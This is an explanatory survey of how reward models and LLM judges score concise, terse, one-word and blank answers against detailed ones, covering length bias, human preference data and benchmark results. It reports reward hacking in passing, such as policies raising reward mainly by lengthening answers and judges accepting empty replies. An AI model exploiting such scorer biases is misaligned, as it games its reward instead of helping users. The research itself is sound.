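# How reward models score short, one-word and blank answers compared with detailed ones

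## What does a reward model score, and how can answer length affect it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. Developers of large language models use this score as a stand-in for human judgement, so a higher score should mean that people would like the response more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

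Researchers have found that many reward models give longer answers higher scores, even though nobody programs them to do so. Training on these scores can then lead the policy to write longer answers. Most published work concerns this bias toward length. There is less evidence on very short outputs, such as a single word or an empty reply, although reward models score them by the same process.

### Preference pairs

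A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response a judge preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes several ways of collecting them. In the classic arrangement, a paid annotator chats with a model, receives two candidate replies and marks a preference on a scale, for example a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Other projects ask for a rating of each response from 1 to 5, then pair the best-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Some projects use no human judge and instead pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem, as the chosen response, with an incorrect one, as the rejected response. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where members of the public send any prompt to two anonymous models and pick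 the better answer, or select "tie" or "both are bad".

The chosen response only has to be preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong. Developers also usually keep only which response was preferred, not how strongly, so the data looks the same whether a detailed answer narrowly beat a terse one or was far better. Meta added a margin for preference strength to the training objective for Llama 2, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

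### From pairs to scores

The usual reward model is a language model with one small layer added. The layer takes the network's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) and converts it into a score, r. To connect scores with labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1950s statistics for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

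If a detailed answer scores 2.0 and a terse answer to the same prompt scores 0.6, the difference is 1.4. Since 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)) is about 0.80, the reward model predicts that the detailed answer would win about 80% of the time.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked the detailed answer, the loss here is about 0.22, and the update moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator picked the terse answer, the loss is about 1.62, and the update moves the scores closer together, four times as strongly. Over many comparable pairs, these updates balance once the predicted probability matches the observed share of wins. If annotators choose the detailed answer four times in five, the gap between the scores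 settles near 1.4.

The gap between two answers' scores therefore measures how consistently people prefer one answer, but is a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. If every annotator found the detailed answer slightly better, it would win every comparison, and training would keep widening the gap.

The formula has no term for length, but the network processes the whole response, and training strengthens any feature of the text that helps to separate chosen from rejected responses. Where longer responses win more often, for whatever reason, a score that rises with length reduces the loss. Suppose someone pads the terse answer above with words that add nothing, and its score rises from 0.6 to 1.6. The predicted win rate of the detailed answer then falls from 80% to about 60%, though neither answer has become more useful. That one-point increase is length bias, a difference in score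 that length causes while quality stays fixed. If the added words had supplied an explanation the user needed, the higher score would have been deserved. Length bias can also favour short answers.

Chosen and rejected responses in preference data may differ only slightly in length. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. These differences are too small to separate the two groups by length alone.

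### What a score means on its own

A score of 0.6 has no meaning on its own. Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 10.6, and the prediction is still 80%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Training therefore doesn't determine whether a terse answer to one question should score higher than a detailed answer to another. An average score for short answers across many prompts can mislead, because the prompts that attract short answers may have higher or lower scores for all answers.

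Raw scores are even harder to compare across reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same prompt and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. Across the tokens the models shared, the mean score was −30.4 in one model and 16.6 in another. The spread also varied so much that a gap of 1.4 would be unremarkable in one model, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, but enormous in another, with a variance under 0.001. Benchmarks avoid this problem by checking only whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, as Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *VerifyBench*.

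### Three kinds of scorer

The scalar reward model described so far receives a prompt and a response and returns a number. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses in words, and a program then extracts the verdict from the text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that combine the two by writing a critique and then outputting a number. A verifier also receives a reference answer and decides whether the response matches it.

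Scalar reward models, LLM judges and verifiers treat detail differently. Any credit a scalar reward model gives for detail is implicit in its learned weights. An LLM judge has written instructions, which can conflict. One widely used judge prompt, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists depth and level of detail among the criteria and a few lines later includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." A judge that follows both instructions has to reward detail without rewarding the length it adds. A verifier should give no credit for detail, because a bare "42" matches a reference answer of 42 as well as a page of working does.

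Verifiers also make mistakes. They can be fixed rules, prompted language models or models trained for the job. Yan and colleagues tested all three types on 2,000 responses, half of them correct. A popular rule-based checker judged 85.6% of numerical answers correctly but only 51.6% of free-text answers, which is close to chance. The best prompted model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reached 95.9% overall and 87.9% on a harder set of responses on which other models had disagreed. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by more than two to one in the hard set, and the researchers attributed this to larger models' tendency to accept incorrect answers. Some judges accept responses with no content at all.

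### How scores shape a model's output

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. This does not change the language model. In rejection sampling, developers also fine-tune the model on the top-scoring responses. They commonly sample 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

Picking a winner uses the order of the scores and ignores the gaps. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue on these grounds that Bradley–Terry is a choice and not a necessity: any score that ranks responses correctly will serve. The same property lets a tiny length bias decide the outcome. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give the example of two answers to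 the question why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, full of bold type, and wrong: it invents an "autumn hormone". The other is concise and right. An open reward model called FsfairX scored the wrong answer at −3.0312 and the right one at −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula that gap amounts to a predicted win rate of 50.4%, practically a toss-up, yet best-of-two sampling would return the wrong answer every time. (The example cannot separate length from formatting, since the wrong answer has more of both.)

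Some rejection-sampling pipelines rank all responses to all prompts in one list and keep the top K. This compares scores across prompts, but reward models are not trained to make those scores comparable. If all responses to prompts that call for brief answers score lower than responses to other prompts, such a pipeline would drop good brief answers along with the bad ones.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The policy generates responses, the scorer rates them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored higher than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of the policy.

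DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) defines "better than expected" as better than the policy's other attempts. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets credit based on how far its score is above or below the group's average. Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary constant for the prompt. The standard version then divides by the spread of scores within the group. This matters for length because, when all the responses are about equally good, the division magnifies whatever small differences remain. In a group of two, a score gap of 0.0156 has practically the same effect on the policy as a gap of 1.4. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

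### Four kinds of short answer

Papers often file very different replies under "short". The table gives invented answers to the question about autumn leaves.

| Kind | Example | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | "With less daylight, leaves stop making green chlorophyll, and the yellow and orange pigments underneath show through." | Keeps the needed content and leaves out the rest |
| Terse | "The chlorophyll goes." | States the bare point without explanation |
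| One-word | "Chlorophyll." | Consists of a single word or token |
| Blank or contentless | An empty string, a lone colon, "Let me think about that." | Does not answer the question at all |

A concise answer can be long if the question requires it. Whether a terse answer is good enough depends on the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on different preferences, matches a formal, terse definition of armed robbery to a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty, wordy one to a safety workshop for teenagers. One word is the ideal reply to "What is the capital of France?" but a poor reply to most questions that begin with "why". A lone colon is also a single token, but it counts as a blank answer because it gives the user no information.

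Many responses in ordinary preference data resemble concise and terse answers, so a reward model has had some training in ranking them. One-word and blank replies are probably much rarer in that data. Each preference pair affects training only through the scores of its two responses. If no pair contains a blank reply, no label directly raises or lowers the blank's score, and the model has to extrapolate from what it learned from full answers.

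This is an inference from how the training works, and these sources did not measure it. Typical lengths of several hundred characters are consistent with it, but a median does not show how many replies are one word long, and a dataset with many factual questions could contain plenty of them. Filtering may reduce their number. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a pipeline that discards any pair whose rejected response falls below a length threshold, on the view that short, uninformative responses tend to come from unclear prompts. That pipeline uses the remaining pairs to train a policy directly, but the same filter applied to a reward model's data would remove the examples that train it to give low scores to bad short answers.

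*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reviews work in which reward models trained on a fixed dataset gave improper scores to responses unlike those in the data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports extrapolation to lengths outside the training data, though in a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. How a reward model scores unfamiliar responses may depend partly on the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and on Google's Gemma rank individual words differently, and traced the difference to the language models.

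## Do people prefer detailed answers to short ones?

When people compare two answers from language models, they choose the longer one somewhat more often, though the margin is small in some datasets and varies with the question and the person judging. The reasons matter because reward models learn from these choices. People may pick longer answers because they contain more information, which is plausible for many questions but hard to establish from votes alone. Researchers also claim that people would pick the longer answer even if both contained the same information, but they have rarely tested this on people.

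### How often the longer answer wins

In HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between assistant replies that Anthropic released in 2022, chosen replies are on average less than 2% longer than rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports a weak positive relationship between a reply's length and the chance that annotators chose it.

Reddit votes give clearer evidence of a preference for detail. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) treats the more upvoted of two comments as the preferred one. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model with 50 automatically discovered features to predict these preferences. "Is longer and more detailed" had a coefficient of +0.170 and "provides minimal detail and context" had one of −0.172, which put both among the ten strongest features. A "more direct messaging style" also had a positive coefficient (+0.144), so Reddit users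 seem to reward both detail and directness.

Whether people prefer the longer answer may depend on how much longer it is. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that human annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was too large. Neither tendency was very strong.

Even when long answers win much more often, it can be hard to tell whether people prefer them for their length or their quality. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs at several levels of quality. People preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons, so either preference could explain the result.

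### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has enough public votes to estimate the effect of length statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the leaderboard. LMSYS was the group running the site at the time. With length alone, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γz)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in length between their answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. LMSYS measured the difference relative to the total length, as (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), and then normalised it. Before normalisation, a 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. This suits short answers, since 20 extra tokens can change a one-line reply far more than a long essay.

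The full version also counted Markdown lists, headers and bold text. LMSYS estimated the following coefficients when it included different features in the regression.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between two equally strong models, one extra unit of normalised length raises the predicted win rate from 50% to about 56%. One extra unit of lists raises it to less than 51%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

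An effect of this size can reorder a leaderboard whose top models are close together. Controlling for both length and Markdown dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. Models can lose votes for plain formatting as well as for brevity. The same controls raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, mostly because of formatting. Controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th, while controlling for Markdown alone moved it to 8th.

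*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the Arena method to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a separate leaderboard based on user votes that also adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

The length coefficient of 0.249 combines the appeal of useful detail with that of sheer length, in unknown proportions, so it doesn't prove that voters reward padding. LMSYS described its analysis as observational and gave the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation could make an answer both longer and better. If a voter picks the worked solution because it is right, the regression still attributes part of that preference to length.

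### When both answers contain the same information

A direct test would show people two versions of the same answer, one padded with words that add nothing. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes suitable edits, such as inserting filler, repeating a sentence or paraphrasing. If the preference flips after such an edit, length caused the flip. Kim, Oh and Lee applied the test to reward models, not to people.

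Kim and colleagues state that human annotators often prefer longer responses even when the content is the same. They cite two papers from 2023, one about how language models label preferences and one that proposes a training method to reduce length bias. Neither is mainly an experiment on human raters, so they are weak evidence for a claim about people.

Their rules for diagnosing length bias also barely allow for a preference for brevity. When two answers are equally good, choosing the longer one counts as length bias, while choosing the shorter one counts as "implausible". But someone who can get the same information in fewer words has a good reason to choose the shorter answer.

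*JudgmentBench* tried to separate the effects of length and quality by bringing annotators back to compare the original "excellent" outputs with new, longer outputs from a lower quality level. The paper warns that comparing win rates before and after this change still doesn't separate length bias from quality. A longer output from a lower level may contain useful material that its shorter predecessor left out.

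Indirect evidence also suggests that people care less about length than some automatic judges do. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a regression to estimate which answers that judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. Adjusting for length raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. If Arena voters had rewarded length as strongly as the judge did, the adjustment should have made the rankings agree less. But these are rankings of whole models, so they can't show how people would judge a padded copy of one answer.

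Holding length constant and varying the content is easier. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this statistically for seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few features, and had a language model describe each feature. They estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in word count held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because correctness might have dominated the votes.

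Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, a direct, on-topic answer raised the predicted win rate by 36 percentage points, while using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14. People therefore prefer some kinds of content and presentation even among answers of the same length. This makes it more plausible that longer answers do better partly because they contain useful detail. But these findings are correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out, and the features may not have caused the choices.

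Their control for length is also weaker for very short answers than for long ones. It uses the difference in word count, so going from one word to 20 counts the same as going from 400 to 419. Adding 19 words can turn a bare label into an explanation, but readers may be unable to notice the same addition to a 400-word answer.

### When people choose the shorter answer

Many individual votes go to the shorter answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*BIASREDUCER*, 2026) took 1,000 such votes from Arena Human Preference 140K, a public release of about 140,000 Arena votes, to test reward models. They called the set Arena-StyleConflict.

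They first kept only English conversations with a single turn, no code and a clear human preference. They then looked for pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and used at least as much Markdown, and sampled 1,000 in which the voter had chosen the shorter response. A scorer's accuracy on this sample is therefore the share of pairs in which it picks the shorter response.

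The set therefore shows that people sometimes prefer a shorter, less formatted response, but not how often, because the researchers selected the pairs for that outcome. It also doesn't show whether the shorter response won because it was concise, because it was less cluttered, or because the longer one was wrong. The shorter response can still be long, since 300 words against 390 meets the threshold. The set is useful for testing whether a reward model can prefer the shorter of two ordinary answers, but it may contain few or no one-word replies.

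Short answers probably suit some questions better. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length depends on the question. They expect users to want more detail for open-ended requests such as "Explain to me like I'm five", and a direct answer to questions such as "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" The examples are debatable, since an explanation for a five-year-old arguably needs simplicity more than length. For their experiments, the researchers also sorted the data by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer, so the categories partly reflect the votes they are supposed to explain.

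Bu and colleagues' comparison of Reddit topics is better evidence. They measured the correlation between length and human ratings for SHP comments about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and found that its strength differed by topic.

The setting also affects whether people accept a brief remark in place of a full answer. Movva and colleagues found that, with length held constant, a flippant joke raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, which are often brief, but HH-RLHF annotators preferred them when the request was violent or illegal.

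### When raters disagree about the same answers

People comparing the same two answers can disagree about length. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside slight preferences and ties, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

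The researchers read samples of these disagreements and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. These percentages are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately on the labels (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6).

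In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word list of factors to consider. The other is 53 words long and begins by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. Someone with no idea what to buy might want the list, but someone looking for a quick opinion might find it tiresome.

Singhal and colleagues had earlier found a bias toward longer answers in preference data as a whole. Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because most annotators can tend to prefer longer answers while a sizeable minority consistently prefers shorter ones.

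Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much individuals differ. Annotators differed most, by far, on the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points. On average they disfavored paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. This finding is about format, not length, but it shows that a strong average preference can coexist with a stable minority preference for the opposite.

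Developers usually discard this disagreement before training. They commonly take the majority vote, so if three out of four annotators choose the 356-word answer, the training data marks it as the winner. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement altogether. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and found an average score gap of 1.57 between the two answers when no annotator opposed the majority. The gap was almost as large, at 1.34, when annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

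### Is the preference for length a mistake?

One view is that raters use length as a shortcut, because checking every claim in two long answers takes effort and the longer one looks more thorough. Wu and Aji found some evidence that raters handle flawed answers badly. In *Style Over Substance*, they asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws, and reported a "concerning bias" in the ratings of answers with factual errors. On this view, a reward model that favours length has learned its raters' mistakes, and developers should remove the effect.

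The opposing view is that people often need detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes in its discussion of limitations that a summary with supporting evidence is more useful than a vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for long answers. The paper presents a method for removing length bias but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length.

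Agreement with human labels can't show whether raters are right to favour long answers. Bu and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model agreed with 62% of human choices, while two models trained to ignore length agreed with 58–59%. They take this as a sign that length legitimately influences people's preferences. But if raters had wrongly favoured long answers, a reward model that corrected the mistake would also agree with them less often.

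More votes of the same kind wouldn't help either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if it makes no difference to an answer's true quality once the answer's other features are known. They point out that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are spurious. Length is especially hard to classify because it can come with explanation, evidence or padding.

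A controlled experiment could separate the effect of length from that of useful detail, at least for particular kinds of question. Researchers would need to add padding to some answers and useful detail to others, then ask people to compare each version with the original. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and Markdown.

People seem to prefer detailed answers partly because the detail is useful and partly by mistake, which fits the evidence so far better than either explanation alone. They still favor direct and relevant answers when length is held constant, so length alone doesn't explain their preferences. But these studies don't rule out that people also favor answers that merely look thorough. Disagreement between people doesn't always mean that one of them is mistaken, either. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual taste or unclear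 prompts, and two people can reasonably want different amounts of detail about necklaces.

### What an average across prompts hides

Suppose people choose the longer answer 70% of the time on seven prompts out of ten, and the shorter answer 70% of the time on the other three. Overall, the longer answer wins 58% of comparisons. People have a clear preference on every prompt, but a developer who saw only the overall figure might conclude that they slightly prefer longer answers on all ten. A reward model that adds a small bonus for length everywhere would then reward longer answers too little on the first seven prompts and favor them on the other three, where people usually prefer the shorter one.

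A small average gap, such as the one in HH-RLHF, could hide the same pattern. The lengths alone don't show whether annotators are nearly indifferent to length or have strong preferences in opposite directions that cancel out. Style control has a similar limitation, because each regression estimates one length effect for all the prompts it includes.

Prompts that ask for brevity are worth studying separately. If a user asks for one sentence and receives five paragraphs, the long answer has failed to follow the instruction, however good its content. A vote for the short answer is then weak evidence of how much detail the person generally likes. The analyses of human votes described here don't report a separate length effect for such prompts, so we can't tell from them how consistently people vote against answers that ignore a request for brevity.

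The datasets discussed here contain written answers, not spoken ones. People may prefer shorter answers in speech, because someone listening to a voice assistant has to wait for the useful part of a long answer, while a reader can skim to it. Votes on written text can't confirm this, and they provide no direct evidence of what listeners want for training a reward model.

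## How do reward models score concise answers against detailed ones?

Early reward models learned the human preference for longer answers and exaggerated it. In one 2023 experiment, nearly all of the reward a policy gained in training came from writing longer answers. Newer reward models are less consistent. Several give a correct solution a lower score when it is padded, but a closely related model usually picks the longer of two chat answers, even when a person chose the shorter one. "Concise" means 25 tokens in some of these experiments and 500 in others, so interpreting the scores requires knowing the lengths.

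### When length made up most of the reward

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of conversational replies by a language model, which was told, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the worse reply.

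The researchers measured the correlation between an answer's length and its reward, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line. The correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Yet the longer answer was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one in each dataset, so the reward models' scores depended on length more than would be expected from the data. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

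They then trained policies on these rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. To see how much of the gain came from length, they grouped answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. Rewards would rise within the buckets if a policy wrote better answers of the same length. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the buckets.

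| Dataset | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Length mattered less on Stack, probably because the answers there were already close to the maximum length before training.

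The last column comes from an experiment without a reward model. The researchers rewarded the policy with a formula that takes only the number of tokens, n, and a target length, L:

reward = 1 − |n/L − 1|

For WebGPT, the length-only reward had a target of 156 tokens. Regardless of content, an answer of that length scored 1, an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5, and a single token scored less than 0.01. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models compared each trained policy with the version before training. The policies trained on length alone won about as often as those trained on a learned reward.

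Another comparison suggests that the annotators did not simply favour longer text. Singhal and colleagues also kept the longest of every eight answers from the untrained WebGPT policy. These averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length won 56% with 118 tokens. The researchers hypothesise that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the policy from lengthening its answers through repetition, so it had to make them more descriptive. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

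So a reward for length can produce more informative answers as a side effect. The experiment still counts against the reward models, because a formula that ignores the question did about as well. All the models used the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which is small by current standards. Most of the answers ran to a hundred tokens or more, so the results are better evidence about ordinary answers than about one-line replies.

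### Where extra words count most

A single correlation doesn't show whether 20 extra tokens matter as much in a long answer as in a short one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* examines this question. The researchers trained ordinary reward models on 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with no protection against length bias. They then trained a much smaller network to predict the scores from only the number of tokens in the response, so it could learn only how scores tend to change with length.

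The fitted curve rises steeply and in nearly a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. An earlier version of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the May 2025 preprint, also described a steep linear rise for short responses, but reported a slower rise for medium ones and erratic variation for long ones.

On such a curve, adding 20 tokens raises the expected score about equally for a 10-token reply and a 70-token reply, but hardly changes it for a 250-token reply. Length therefore matters most among short answers, and a one-word reply would have the lowest expected score.

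The curve shows average scores, so it doesn't show how shortening a particular answer would change its score. Short replies in HH-RLHF may score badly because many of them dodge the question, which annotators in that dataset disliked even when comparing answers of equal length. One-word replies are also probably rare there, so the far left of the curve may rest on very few examples.

The paper also reports that the reward models agreed with annotators more often when the annotators had chosen the longer response. The model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed in 81% of pairs when people had chosen the longer response and in 57% when they had chosen the shorter one. The model built on Gemma-2-9B agreed in 81% and 48% of pairs, respectively, so when people preferred the shorter response, it gave the longer one a higher score slightly more than half the time.

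These figures allow a rough check on whether reward models exaggerate the human preference for longer responses. People chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs and the shorter one in 40%, and the rest were equal in length. Excluding the equal-length pairs, people chose the longer response 59% of the time, the Qwen-based model about 65% and the Gemma-based model about 69%. Even a good reward model should show some exaggeration, because choosing a winner turns a slight preference into a definite choice. If people favoured the longer answer by 59 to 41 on every prompt, the most accurate model would choose it every time.

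### A controlled test with padded solutions

In ordinary preference pairs, the longer answer usually differs in content too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) varied length while keeping the final answer fixed. It used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, because a correct solution can be short or long.

The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect attempt per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words. They prompted the same model to make the correct solution at least two to three times as long by adding explanation, while keeping the same answer. These rewrites averaged 477 words. Five reward models scored all three texts. A reward model without length bias should rank the original correct solution and its longer rewrite above the incorrect solution equally often.

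| Reward model | Correct solution wins at about 171 words | Correct solution wins at about 477 words | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the usual bias toward longer answers. It couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, and its score of 83.7% on the padded versions reflects their length rather than mathematical skill.

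The four newer models have the opposite bias. All of them were good at identifying the correct solution at its original length and worse once it was padded. The AllenAI model changed most, scoring the wrong solution above the correct one on 18.8% of problems before the padding and 43.8% after. Padding therefore turned a correct ranking into an incorrect one on at least a quarter of the problems.

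Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the newer models' developers, who had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare the same reward model with and without the curation. There is better evidence that the models react to verbosity itself. Each model's internal state has a direction that separates verbose from concise solutions, and when the researchers removed it, three of the four newer models recovered most of the lost accuracy. The fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, improved only from 67.7% to 69.8%, which was not statistically significant.

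Whether the lower scores are a mistake depends on what the reward model is for. A person checking homework might reasonably prefer 171 words to 477 if both reach the right answer, so a small penalty for padding would be fair. A penalty so large that a wrong solution scores higher than a padded correct one is much harder to defend. The rewrites may also contain confusion or small errors, which an 8-billion-parameter model can introduce when it writes three times as much.

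The concise solutions in this test are full worked solutions of about 170 words. The test contains no 20-word solutions or bare numbers, so it can't show how any of the five models would score them. A reward model that marks down 477 words of padding might also mark down a bare answer such as "42" because it shows no working.

### Why the same model can seem to favour both long and short answers

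Fein and colleagues also found that these five models all tended to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models, which had penalised longer solutions on GSM8K.

Much of this apparent contradiction probably comes from pooling scores from different prompts, even though those scores aren't comparable. If prompts that attract long answers also have higher scores, the pooled scores will correlate with length even when length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same prompt.

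The researchers could separate the two effects because they had 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Across the five models, the correlation between length and reward had an average magnitude of 0.32 with all the prompts pooled, but 0.10 within each prompt. On GSM8K, the correlation within each problem was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models.

Among ordinary attempts at the same mathematics problem, length has little effect on the newer reward models' scores. The models penalize length when someone deliberately makes a solution almost three times as long. The 64 ordinary attempts probably don't differ that much in length, and none was deliberately verbose.

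Two of the older results probably overstate how much a reward model's score would change if one answer became longer. The curve from HH-RLHF mixes answers to different prompts, and Singhal and colleagues computed their correlations over batches of examples, which would normally mix prompts too. The experiment with the length-only reward doesn't have this problem because it didn't rely on a correlation.

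### RM-Bench

Some of the answers in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) are much shorter than the GSM8K solutions. The benchmark has a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote most of these answers. The researchers then had it produce three versions of every answer: the original with Markdown formatting, a detailed version in plain text, and a concise summary of the key information.

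The concise versions of correct answers average 25 tokens in the benchmark's safety part and 40 in its general chat part, or about one or two sentences. They average 319 tokens in mathematics and 503 in code, so the average concise program is longer than the average detailed chat answer in plain text, which is 351 tokens.

In the paper's opening example, the open reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat that correctly mentioned quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

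The benchmark has three versions of each answer, so there are nine ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes how the benchmark sorts these pairs by style into three groups of three. The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one in the "easy" pairs, matches its style in the "normal" pairs, and is plainer in the "hard" pairs, such as a concise correct answer paired with a detailed incorrect one. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three groups.

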